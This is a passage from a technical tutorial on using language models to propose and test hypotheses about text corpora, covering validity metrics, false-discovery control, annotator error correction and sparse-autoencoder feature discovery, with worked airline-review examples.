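With *p* = 0.22 and *q* = 0.5, this gives 0.16 × 0.25/0.1716 = 0.23. Separation therefore depends on the sizes of the two sets, as do precision and F1. If the analyst had 2,000 reviews of the main airline, and 14% of them still mentioned fees, precision would fall to 0.18, F1 to 0.22 and separation to 0.10. Validity, recall, and both kinds of accuracy would stay the same. This makes it risky to compare precision or F1 across datasets.

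Another weakness of F1 is that it can be high for a hypothesis that doesn't distinguish the two groups of reviews. "Is about an airline" is true of all 400 reviews, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. That is higher than the fee hypothesis's F1, even though "is about an airline" has a validity of zero.

### Broad and narrow hypotheses

A hypothesis that applies to only a few texts can have the same validity as one that applies to most of them, as two more invented hypotheses show.

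| Hypothesis | Subsidiary | Main airline | Validity | Precision | Recall | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions paying to print a boarding pass" | 16% | 0% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| "mentions an extra fee" | 30% | 14% | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| "complains about something" | 90% | 74% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Only a few reviews fit the boarding-pass hypothesis, but all of them are the subsidiary's, and an airline could act on that finding. "Complains about something" is true of nearly all the subsidiary's reviews, but also of most of the main airline's. Validity alone does not distinguish these cases, so the two percentages are more informative than their difference.

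Separation scores can hide the same contrast. In restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues found that mentions of food poisoning went with ratings 2.32 stars lower, and criticism of the service, staff or management with ratings 2.25 stars lower. Although these differences are similar, food poisoning explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, while criticism of the service explained 61%. This share, R², equals the squared separation score times *p*(1 − *p*), divided by the variance of the ratings, where *p* is the fraction of reviews with the label. The figures imply that food poisoning comes up in at most about 1% of the reviews, so it can't explain many bad ratings.

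### How many texts are enough?

Even if fees were equally common in both airlines' reviews, two random samples would rarely contain exactly the same share. The standard error measures how much a difference typically varies by chance. For two sets of *n* texts, with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

√( (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n* )

The *z* score is the difference divided by its standard error. With 200 reviews per airline, the standard error is 0.041 and *z* is about 3.9. With 50 per airline and the same percentages, the standard error doubles to 0.081 and *z* is about 2.0. The 95% confidence interval for the true validity is about 0.08 to 0.24 with the larger sample and about 0 to 0.32 with the smaller one.

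If the fee hypothesis were the only one tested, the sample of 50 reviews would be just enough, because its p-value of 0.025 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But suppose it was one of 60 hypotheses that the proposer wrote. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. Each hypothesis then needs a p-value below 0.05/60 = 0.00083, or a *z* of about 3.1. The result from 50 reviews misses this threshold, while the result from 200 reviews is well below it, with a p-value of about 0.00004.

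At these rates, *z* reaches the corrected threshold with about 130 reviews per airline. But chance pushes the measured difference below the true one about half the time, so a true difference of this size would pass in only roughly half of all samples of 130. With 200 reviews per airline, it would pass in nearly four out of five samples.

### Why proposing and testing need different texts

The proposer writes hypotheses to fit the texts in its prompt, so they will usually score well on those texts. Choosing the best of many hypotheses also inflates scores. Suppose 60 unrelated hypotheses are each true of 22% of both airlines' reviews, so none of them distinguishes the airlines. On 50 reviews per airline, the best will still have a validity of about 0.19 on average, higher than the fee hypothesis's 0.16.

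To correct for multiple tests, the analyst has to know how many hypotheses to correct for. When 60 hypotheses are tested on fresh texts, that number is 60. When they are tested on the texts the proposer read to write them, the number is unknown, because the proposer would have written other hypotheses if those texts had contained other coincidences.

Social scientists have the same problem when they read documents to decide what to measure. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that text makes the problem worse, because there are so many ways to categorise a document and people can easily justify a category after seeing the results. A less obvious problem they describe is that random assignment can change what researchers measure, so the experiment has no single effect to estimate. Suppose an experiment has two pairs of people. If treated,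 the first pair would write about candidates' morals and the second about polarisation. If untreated, the first pair would write about taxes and the second about immigration. Researchers who treat only the first pair see only morals and immigration, and will probably choose those two categories. If they treat one person from each pair instead, they see all four topics.

Egami and colleagues' remedy is to split the documents at random, choose the categories using one part, and use the other part only once, for the final estimate. They suggest an even split by default. Using more of the documents for discovery allows more complicated or more precise categories but makes the estimate less precise. Revising the categories after seeing the test results loses the benefit of the split, and even preliminary processing must leave out the test documents. They also recommend fixing the labels and the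 plan for correcting for multiple tests before opening the test set.

A random split can still leak training examples into the held-out data if the dataset contains duplicates. Movva and colleagues studied headlines from thousands of experiments, and some headlines appeared in more than one experiment. Splitting by experiment would have put some headlines in both the training and the held-out data, so they made sure that no headline appeared in both.

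In Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system, an annotator model first filtered the hypotheses on the proposer's half of the corpus. The hypothesis "mentions lack of legroom" had a validity of 0.38 there and 0.16 in the crowdworkers' final test. Selecting hypotheses for their high scores probably explains only a small part of that 0.22 drop. The filter's p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ implies a standard error of roughly 0.027, so picking the best of 60 hypotheses would inflate a score by about 0.06. The rest probably comes from differences between the model's labels and people's.

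### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni's guarantee is stricter than most exploratory work needs. An analyst who reports twenty differences between two airlines can usually tolerate one that is wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, instead proposed limiting the expected share of discoveries that are false.

Their procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th one with a limit of (*i*/*m*) × *q*, where *q* is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. It finds the last p-value within its limit and keeps that hypothesis and all those before it. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares how much human and model writing varies, applies this rule to groups of 20 tests with *q* = 0.05. The limits are then 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the second smallest,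 and 0.05 for the largest.

The rule works because worthless hypotheses produce small p-values at a known rate. Suppose 15 of the 60 airline hypotheses have p-values of 0.025 or less. If all 60 were worthless, we would expect 60 × 0.025 = 1.5 of them to have p-values that small by chance. So at most about 1.5 of the 15, or 10%, should be worthless. The fee hypothesis tested on 50 reviews fails Bonferroni, but it would pass at *q* = 0.10 if its p-value were the fifteenth smallest. If no other hypothesis had a small p-value, it would need a p-value below 0.0017.

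Zhong and colleagues applied this correction to their 21 discoveries. The cut-off they report, 7%, is looser than the usual 5% because most of the 21 did well. They had picked the 21 from 3,296 discoveries the system produced, choosing ones that were relevant, easy for crowdworkers to judge, and likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts, so the 21 are not typical of its output. Testing them cost about $1,500. The 10% limit applies only to the 13 that passed, not to the thousands that nobody tested.

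Skipping the statistical test can let through many false discoveries. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They tried several existing methods that rely on the searching model's judgement to decide what counts as a discovery. They then tried to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries, and estimated a false discovery rate of 0.4 or more for every method.

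The researchers then used half of the queries to find hypotheses and half to test them. For the tests, they used a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real effect, like the money left from a $1 stake in a fair game, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect. The standard procedure's guarantee can fail when tests depend on each other in complicated ways, as tests of hypotheses about overlapping behaviours often do. With e-values, the guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related.

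This protection makes discoveries harder to confirm. One standard conversion from p to e is 1/(2√*p*), which gives the fee hypothesis an e-value of about 80 with 200 reviews per airline. With 60 hypotheses and a 10% limit, the basic rule keeps *k* hypotheses only if each has an e-value of at least 600/*k*. The fee hypothesis would pass only if seven others were about as strong, whereas it would pass alone under Benjamini-Hochberg. Madras and colleagues used a somewhat stronger version of the rule, which brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

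Part of this loss comes from fixing the number of hypotheses in advance. If a researcher plans for 100 tests and runs 50, each hypothesis must have twice as much evidence as necessary. The researchers' method, DISCO, bases the required evidence on the number of hypotheses actually tested. To keep the guarantee, its main version hides the target model's outputs from the model that chooses what to test next, and shows that model only a rough category for the evidence so far. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods that guaranteed the same 10% limit.

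### Redundant hypotheses

None of these corrections removes paraphrases. If "mentions an extra fee" passes, "complains about a surcharge" will probably pass too, and the analyst will count one finding twice. A regression on all the hypotheses can expose the overlap. It predicts the target variable from a weighted sum of all the labels, and each weight measures how much a hypothesis adds once the others are known.

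Suppose the surcharge hypothesis also holds for 60 of the subsidiary's reviews and 28 of the main airline's, and its labels differ from the fee hypothesis's on only eight of the 400 reviews. Tested alone, each hypothesis has a *z* of 3.9. In a joint regression, only those eight reviews can be used to separate their effects, and both *z* scores fall to about 0.7. Neither hypothesis looks significant, although fees clearly matter. The analyst should remove only one of them and run the regression again.

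Movva and colleagues allow each method 20 hypotheses, run a joint regression on held-out data, and count the hypotheses with a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* also counts hypotheses that pass a joint regression with a Bonferroni correction. Its "false discovery rate" is the share of accepted hypotheses that experts rejected, not the quantity that Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure controls.

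Redundant hypotheses can pass this test if the sample is large enough. With 10,000 reviews and the same rate of disagreement, the fee and surcharge hypotheses would each have a *z* of about 3.4 in the joint regression, and both would pass. Something like this seems to have happened when Movva and colleagues tested the hypotheses from HypoGeniC on 10,000 held-out restaurant reviews. The twelve that passed included two that a reader would call the same hypothesis, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" and "expresses disappointment with the overall experience or ambiance". Their separation scores were −2.42 and −2.43, and each explained 67% of the variation in ratings.

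### Significant but tiny

Large samples also make small differences significant. Suppose fees appeared in 22% of one airline's reviews and 20% of the other's. With about 8,200 reviews per airline, the difference would be significant even after correcting for 60 tests. With 200 per airline, *z* would be only 0.5. The number of significant hypotheses therefore depends partly on how much data the researchers set aside. Movva and colleagues held out 4,400 headline pairs so they could detect more effects. Counts of significant hypotheses are a fair way to compare methods tested on the same held-out data, but comparing counts across datasets means little.

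In the same study, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was a significant predictor of a congressional speaker's party, with a separation score of 0.01. Republicans' share of the speeches on growth was only one percentage point higher than their share of the other speeches.

A joint regression can also find an effect that the separation score misses. For restaurant reviews, the hypothesis "comments on portion size" was significant in the regression despite a separation of only 0.02 stars. The same regression included "describes generosity in portion sizes", which was associated with ratings 0.69 stars higher. Once the regression accounts for praise of large portions, the remaining comments on portion size are presumably mostly complaints, so the first hypothesis helps predict the rating even though it predicts almost nothing alone. An analyst needs both the separation score and the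 regression weight to notice this.

### Weak hypotheses that predict well together

A hypothesis with a low score can still be useful as part of a set. Suppose the analyst finds ten hypotheses like the one about fees, each true of 30% of the subsidiary's reviews and 14% of the main airline's, and the ten labels are independent of each other within each airline. Given one random review from each airline, choosing the one that fits a single hypothesis identifies the subsidiary's review 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing the one that fits more of the ten identifies it about 80% of the time. The subsidiary's reviews fit three of the ten on average and the main airline's fit 1.4, and chance variation in the labels partly cancels out in the total.

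Real hypotheses overlap, so combining them helps less. On headlines, the 15 significant hypotheses that Movva and colleagues found had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, each barely better than guessing which headline in a pair got more clicks. All 20 of their hypotheses together reached 0.69. The one significant hypothesis from a topic model had an AUC of 0.59, higher than any of the 15, but the topic model's 20 hypotheses together reached only 0.62. Keeping only the hypotheses with the highest individual scores can therefore produce a worse set than choosing weaker hypotheses that cover different texts.

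## How far can the annotator be trusted?

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. Real annotators make mistakes, and labelling more texts doesn't remove them. Mistakes make a true difference look smaller when they are equally common in both sets, and can create a difference where none exists when they are more common in one set.

### What a label measures

D5's labels average how certain three crowdworkers were, rather than recording the majority's answer. Zhong and colleagues had each worker choose one of six answers. "Certainly yes" scored 1, "likely yes" 0.75, "neutral" 0.5, "likely no" 0.25 and "certainly no" 0. The sixth answer, "confusing", counted as two scores of 0.5, which pulled the average further towards the middle than "neutral" did. If two workers are certain that a review mentions a fee and the third is confused, the label is 0.75, whereas a majority vote would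 make it 1.

Paying three people for every label is too expensive, so a model assigns most of the labels. The D5 annotator was Flan-T5, trained on crowdworkers' average ratings of 3,138 hypothesis-text pairs. Its labels therefore predict crowdworkers' answers, including any mistakes they tend to make. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks, such as classifying uses of the word "like". They point out that agreement with reference labels measures how closely a model follows a working definition but can't establish that the definition is sound.

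Some hypotheses are vague in ways people notice only when applying them. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions people" applies to "I woke up this morning", which mentions only one person. Zhong and colleagues suggest rewriting the hypothesis as "mentions one or more humans".

Other hypotheses are clear but need an expert. Judging whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable" takes a lawyer, and a majority vote of crowdworkers can't replace one. A little training may not be enough either. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 language students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed an emotion, judged someone's behaviour or assessed a thing. After a semester of practice, the students still didn't reach high agreement. Language models came closer than the students to an experienced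 linguist's labels, with an F1 of 0.77 after fine-tuning. But those labels came from one person, and most or all of the students were working in a second language.

### How errors change a difference

Let *s* be the annotator's sensitivity, the chance that it labels a text 1 when the hypothesis is true. Let *f* be its false-positive rate, the chance that it labels a text 1 when the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true of a share *p* of the texts, then

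measured rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

If *s* and *f* are the same in both sets, the first *f* cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

measured difference = (*s* − *f*) × true difference

The fee hypothesis is true of 30% of the subsidiary's reviews and 14% of the main airline's. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the measured rates are 30.5% and 16.9%, and validity falls from 0.16 to 0.136. The direction is still right, and always will be if *s* is larger than *f*. The main effect is weaker evidence, since *z* falls from 3.9 to 3.2 with 200 reviews per airline. Precision falls more when a hypothesis is rare. Paying to print a boarding pass came up in 16% of the subsidiary's reviews and none of the main airline's, but false positives would lower its precision from 1.00 to 0.79.

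Cautious answers shrink differences in the same way. If every crowdworker says "likely yes" when a hypothesis is true and "likely no" when it is false, the labels are 0.75 and 0.25, and every measured difference is half its true size even though nobody has made a mistake.

Unequal errors are more dangerous. Suppose fees come up in 20% of both airlines' reviews, and the annotator catches 90% of these mentions. The subsidiary's passengers also write a lot about cheap tickets and poor value, and the annotator mistakes some of these remarks for mentions of a fee. Its false-positive rate is 0.15 for the subsidiary and 0.05 for the main airline:

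subsidiary: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.30

main airline: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22

The measured validity is 0.08 and the true validity is zero, even though the annotator labels 90% of all the reviews correctly. With 200 reviews per airline, *z* is 1.8 and an analyst would probably ignore the result. With 2,000 reviews per airline, *z* is 5.8 and the result would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. Hiding the airline's name from the annotator doesn't help, because the mistakes come from what the passengers wrote.

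Some annotation mistakes come from what psychologists call the halo effect. Someone who has just read "Really love the flight!!" may be inclined to say that it mentions a good breakfast, even though it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this effect and gave them examples.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used 10,000 simulated patient records to compare random labeling errors with errors concentrated in one treatment group. The true effect of a drug on a side effect was 1.0 on the regression's scale. An annotator that got 15% of labels wrong at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and only 1% among the rest, which gave an estimate of 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate and missed side effects mostly among untreated patients, which gave 1.43. Both of the more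 accurate annotators gave estimates further from the truth than the one with random errors, though the third was only slightly further.

### The human check in D5

D5 is one of the few projects in which people re-tested the system's discoveries on held-out texts. The model's labels supported 3,296 discoveries. The researchers picked 21 of these for crowdworkers to test, and 13 passed at a false discovery rate of 10%.

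The 13 discoveries rank similarly by automated and human values, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). With so few discoveries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.9. The calculation also excludes the eight discoveries that failed, where the model and the crowdworkers may have disagreed most.

The sizes match much less well. These are the five discoveries that Zhong and colleagues present in their main table:

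| Hypothesis | Automated validity | Human validity |
|---|---|---|
| "argues for a path forward to promote the fair and just treatment of immigrants" | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech" | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| "mentions lack of legroom" | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| "mentions children or family" | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The automated value was also higher for the other eight. Across all 13 it averaged 0.29, against 0.12 for the crowdworkers.

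Selecting discoveries by their automated score favors lucky samples, but this explains little of the gap. For the legroom hypothesis, it accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.22 difference. The researchers also kept only the discoveries that passed the human test, which raises the human values and makes the gap look smaller.

Selection can also favour the annotator's mistakes. If Flan-T5 makes uneven errors on some hypotheses, as in the fee example, those hypotheses get inflated scores and rise to the top of the list. Testing on fresh texts doesn't correct this, because the same model will make the same mistakes on them.

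The crowdworkers' labels may be at fault too. If their *s* − *f* was only 0.4 and the model's labels were perfect, the human values would be 40% of the automated ones, which is the average ratio. The ratio ranged from 0.20 for "uses vivid imagery and metaphors" to 0.78 for "discusses coronavirus-related topics", but the human values are imprecise, and a constant ratio of 0.4 fits all 13 to within about two standard errors. The variation therefore doesn't establish that the model errs more on vague hypotheses. But an *s* − *f* of 0.4 would mean accepting, say, 70% of true cases and 30% of false ones, which would be poor work from people who had passed a screening test, even allowing for cautious answers.

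Both explanations are probably partly right, and the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. Determining that would require measuring *s* and *f* for the model and for the crowdworkers in each corpus, using a sample of texts with carefully checked labels. Until then, automated validity is a reasonable way to choose which hypotheses to test, but a bad estimate of how large a difference is.

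### Do models label as well as people?

Language models have improved a great deal since Flan-T5, and on political texts recent ones agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept, such as negative campaigning, from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three authors, all doctoral students, independently labelled the texts using the same written instructions, called a codebook.

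They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the seven studies where the three human coders agreed more, alpha was 0.61 among the coders and 0.47 to 0.64 between models and coders. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among the coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and coders. These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The 165 crowdworkers they also recruited agreed with the coders less than the recent models did. This makes it more plausible that noisy crowdworkers account for some of the gap in D5.

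People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the studies with more human agreement, models matched one coder on 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% where those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and unclear instructions, and that a mismatch with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake.

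The human benchmark was rather low, as the researchers acknowledge, because the coders had no training or practice and never discussed hard cases. A trained team would probably agree more, and models might then fall short of it. More importantly for hypothesis testing, agreement is averaged over all the texts, so an annotator can match people well overall and still make most of its mistakes in one of the two sets.

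### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Yang and Wang looked for this problem in two published studies by replacing the human labels with labels from eight language models. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human graders scored the pupils' essays. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with the human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model that agreed most with the graders did not give the estimate closest to theirs. The second study had found that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that result. One of the two, Gemma-3-27B, labelled half of the news fragments differently from a model that reproduced the original finding.

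Two studies are too few to show how common such reversals are. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tried to measure this with 18 models, 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, which is also what validity measures. The researchers tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with a model's labels. They call any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended it.

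With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses that were not significant by human labels became significant. Of those that were significant by human labels, 32% lost significance and 4% became significant in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues combine these into an overall risk of 31%, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, only slightly below the 53% for random labels.

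The 31% partly reflects how the researchers counted wrong conclusions. They counted a p-value of 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence is nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained common far from it. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and the larger ones did better, so current models would probably have a lower risk. It is harder to say how much lower, because the gains from size were already slowing and some tasks had a risk above 50% even when a model's F1 was 0.93.

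Ambiguous texts don't fully explain the errors either. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, and the models still produced wrong conclusions. However, many of their tasks had only one human label per text, so they couldn't identify disputed texts in those tasks.

The wording of the prompt also affects the labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a 2026 paper on measuring concepts in business research, restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other wordings of the same question. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could be chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that a majority vote over several wordings makes labels more stable but doesn't remove the problem. A shift that is the same in both sets doesn't harm validity, because it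 cancels in the subtraction, but a researcher who checks only the overall rate can't tell whether the shift is the same in both.

Being free to choose the model and prompt makes it easy to get a desired result. By choosing among 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, Baumann and colleagues could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses that had no significant difference. With only the seven best models, they could still do so for 70%. An analyst who adjusts the annotator's prompt until a favourite hypothesis passes is doing the same thing, perhaps without realising it. The researchers recommend fixing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

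### Reducing and correcting label errors

The easiest improvement is to write a clearer codebook. For "mentions an extra fee", it could include any charge on top of the ticket price, such as for a bag or a seat, and exclude complaints about the ticket price itself. That rule targets the mistakes that created the false difference earlier. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their tasks, adding definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small older ones got worse with the longer instructions.

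They suggest first labelling a small random sample by hand and revising the rules, then running several models and reading the texts on which the models disagree. In a search for hypotheses, this should be done on the proposer's half of the data.

Some texts stay ambiguous under any rules. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice, once with every ambiguous text labelled 0 and once with every one labelled 1. Suppose ten of each airline's 200 reviews are ambiguous. Of these, the annotator had labelled six of the subsidiary's and four of the main airline's as mentioning a fee. The subsidiary's rate then lies between 27% and 32%, and the main airline's between 12% and 17%. Validity is between 0.10 and 0.20, so fees are more common in the subsidiary's reviews however the ambiguous ones are labelled.

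Disagreement can also come from the readers, for instance when social groups differ over what is offensive. A single average then hides the disagreement. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates each group's view separately and collects more human labels from the groups whose views the model predicts worst.

A second precaution is to use a different model as the annotator. If the proposer interprets "cheap seats" as a mention of a fee when writing a hypothesis, it will probably do the same when labeling. But using a different model doesn't guarantee accurate labels. D5 used GPT-3 as the proposer and Flan-T5 as the annotator, and the automated values were still far above the human ones. Yang and Wang recommend repeating an analysis with several strong models, which reveals results that depend on one model but not mistakes that all the models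 share. In the reading trial, all eight models gave a smaller effect than the human graders' 0.44, so averaging the models would also have given a smaller effect.

Measuring the errors requires human labels on a random sample from each set. The sample has to be random because people who check only the difficult texts will find too many mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a correction called prediction-powered inference:

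corrected rate = model's average label − average of (model's label − human label) in the human-labelled sample

In the example with unequal errors, the model wrongly labels 12% of all the subsidiary's reviews as 1 and 2% as 0. Its rate of 30% is therefore 10 points too high, and subtracting the excess gives the true rate of 20%. For the main airline, the mistakes are 4% and 2%, so the corrected rate is 22% − 2% = 20%. The correction removes the false difference without requiring anyone to know why the model made the mistakes.

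The correction adds uncertainty to the estimate, because the model's average error is measured on a small human-labelled sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the correction that multiplies the model's labels by a weight. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with a weight of 1, it matches the formula above. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate correct on average. The table shows what to expect when, for each airline, the model alone labels 2,000 reviews and both the model and people label another 200.

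| Method | Expected difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.040 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Prediction-powered, best weights (0.52 and 0.72) | 0 | 0.028 |

Using only the model's labels gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. With the best weights, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 400 human labels per airline, so the model halves the human work. A more accurate model would reduce it further. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no can also affect precision.

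A related method, design-based supervised learning, makes the correction text by text, so that the corrected labels can be used in a regression. If each review has a one-in-ten chance of getting a human label, each correction counts ten times, because it also stands in for nine unchecked reviews. A review that the model labelled 1 and a person labelled 0 gets the value 1 − 10 = −9. That value makes no sense for a single review, but the average over all the reviews is right. Every text must have a nonzero chance of getting a human label, and the researcher has to know that chance.

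In Baumann and colleagues' tests, mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no significant difference. The best of these corrections brought this down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrected methods missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%. The model helps in the table, but the table assumes that the analyst knows the best weights, which in practice have to come from the same small sample. In many of the 37 tasks, the model labels were also too poor to add much.

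All these corrections move the result towards what the human labels would show. If the human labelers make uneven mistakes, for instance because of a halo effect, the corrected result will have the same bias.

Each hypothesis also needs its own human labels. Checking 60 hypotheses on 200 reviews from each of two airlines would take 24,000 judgements, even with one person per review. D5 needs fewer human labels because it first uses the model's labels to narrow the list, and people then label held-out texts for the few hypotheses that matter.

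## Can learned features find hypotheses that prompting misses?

A proposer that reads a few texts at a time is likely to miss rare differences. If 2% of the subsidiary's reviews mention damaged luggage, a prompt with 25 of its reviews has only a 9% chance of including two or more that do. A numerical model can use every review, because fitting one to thousands of texts takes little compute, but someone still has to put its parameters into words. Several methods therefore use a numerical model to find a pattern across all the texts, then have a language model read a few texts that show the pattern strongly and describe what they share.

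### From a direction to a sentence

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues used this approach to build statistical models whose parameters are sentences. Any direction in the space of embeddings gives each text a score, the dot product of the direction and the text's embedding. If texts about sport lie mostly in one direction, these scores can stand in for the yes-or-no labels of "is sports-related". A computer can't improve a sentence by nudging it slightly, but it can nudge a direction, so the method fits directions first and looks for sentences afterwards:

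1. Fit several directions at once, so that their scores explain the data as well as possible.
2. For each direction, sort a sample of texts by score and ask a language model what kinds of text come late in the list.
3. Label the sample with each suggested hypothesis, and keep the hypotheses whose labels correlate best with the scores.
4. Replace the direction with the labels of the best hypothesis, and refit the model's weights.
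5. Find the hypothesis whose removal would harm the fit least, fit a new direction in its place while holding the others fixed, and describe that one. Repeat this step several times.

In the last step, the new direction picks up whatever the remaining sentences leave unexplained, so a paraphrase of an existing hypothesis gains nothing.

In clustering, each cluster is a hypothesis, and the model treats all the texts that fit it as equally likely members. A text in a cluster of *n* texts has a loss of log *n*, and a text that fits no cluster has a loss of log *N*, where *N* is the size of the whole collection. The algorithm looks for hypotheses that make the total loss small. With 2,048 texts, each text in a cluster of 128 has a loss of 4.9 instead of 7.6. A hypothesis that is true of every text doesn't reduce the loss, and a very narrow one reduces it a lot for only a few texts.

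For classification, the model is a logistic regression on the labels, so each parameter is a sentence with a weight. In the airline example with 200 reviews each, the odds that a review is about the subsidiary are 60 to 28 if it mentions a fee and 140 to 172 if it doesn't. A classifier with only the fee hypothesis would give it a weight of 0.97, so mentioning a fee multiplies the odds by 2.6. The method also works for texts that arrive over time, with weights that can drift from one text to the next.

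Fitting directions first and refining the sentences afterwards both improved the recovery of known topics. The general method also scored about two F1 points higher than an earlier algorithm made only for clustering. Most of its mistakes were in how broad the clusters were. On encyclopedia entries, for example, one learned cluster, "a specific species of plant or animal", covered two reference topics, "plant" and "animal", and was twice the size of either.

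However, this procedure does not ensure that a fitted direction is easy to describe. The direction that best separates two airlines might mix fees, cramped seats and late departures, which no short sentence describes well.

### Learning the features first

Movva and colleagues instead learn a large set of features without using the target variable, then look for the ones that predict it. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps.

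The first step trains a sparse autoencoder on the texts' embeddings. Each embedding *e* is a list of 1,536 numbers. The network turns it into a list *z* of *M* feature activations, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*A*(*e* − *b*) + *c*))

*ê* = *Dz* + *b*

loss = ‖*e* − *ê*‖²

The matrix *A* computes a raw value for every feature, TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The matrix *D* turns the resulting values back into an embedding, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. The loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt embeddings, plus a term that helps revive features that have stopped activating. Since the network can use only *k* features per text, it rebuilds embeddings best if each feature stands for something that many texts share.

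*M* and *k* control how specific the features are. A small network may have one feature for any mention of prices, while a larger one has separate features for high and low prices. Movva and colleagues used 1,024 features with 32 active at a time for restaurant reviews, and 4,096 with 32 active for congressional speeches. For headlines, they pooled features from a small and a larger network to get both broad and narrow concepts. They chose these sizes by how well the selected features predicted the target variable on validation data, so the target somewhat influences the first step.

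The second step selects features with the lasso, a regression that penalises large weights. For *N* texts with target values *y*, it finds the weights *β* that minimise

(1/*N*) ‖*y* − *Zβ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*β*ⱼ|

where *Z* is a table with one row of activations per text. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero. To get 20 hypotheses, the method adjusts *λ* until exactly 20 features have nonzero weights. If two features activate on nearly the same texts, the lasso tends to keep only one, which a simple ranking by separation score would not do. Yes-or-no targets need a logistic version with the same penalty. For pairs of headlines, the regression uses the difference between the two headlines' activations.

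In the third step, a language model describes each selected feature. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then writes a concept that is present in the first group and absent from the second. The texts usually come from the top and bottom tenths of those that activate the feature at all. GPT-4o does this three times with different samples, producing three candidate concepts. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then labels whether each candidate is present in 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts, and the method keeps the candidate with the highest F1.

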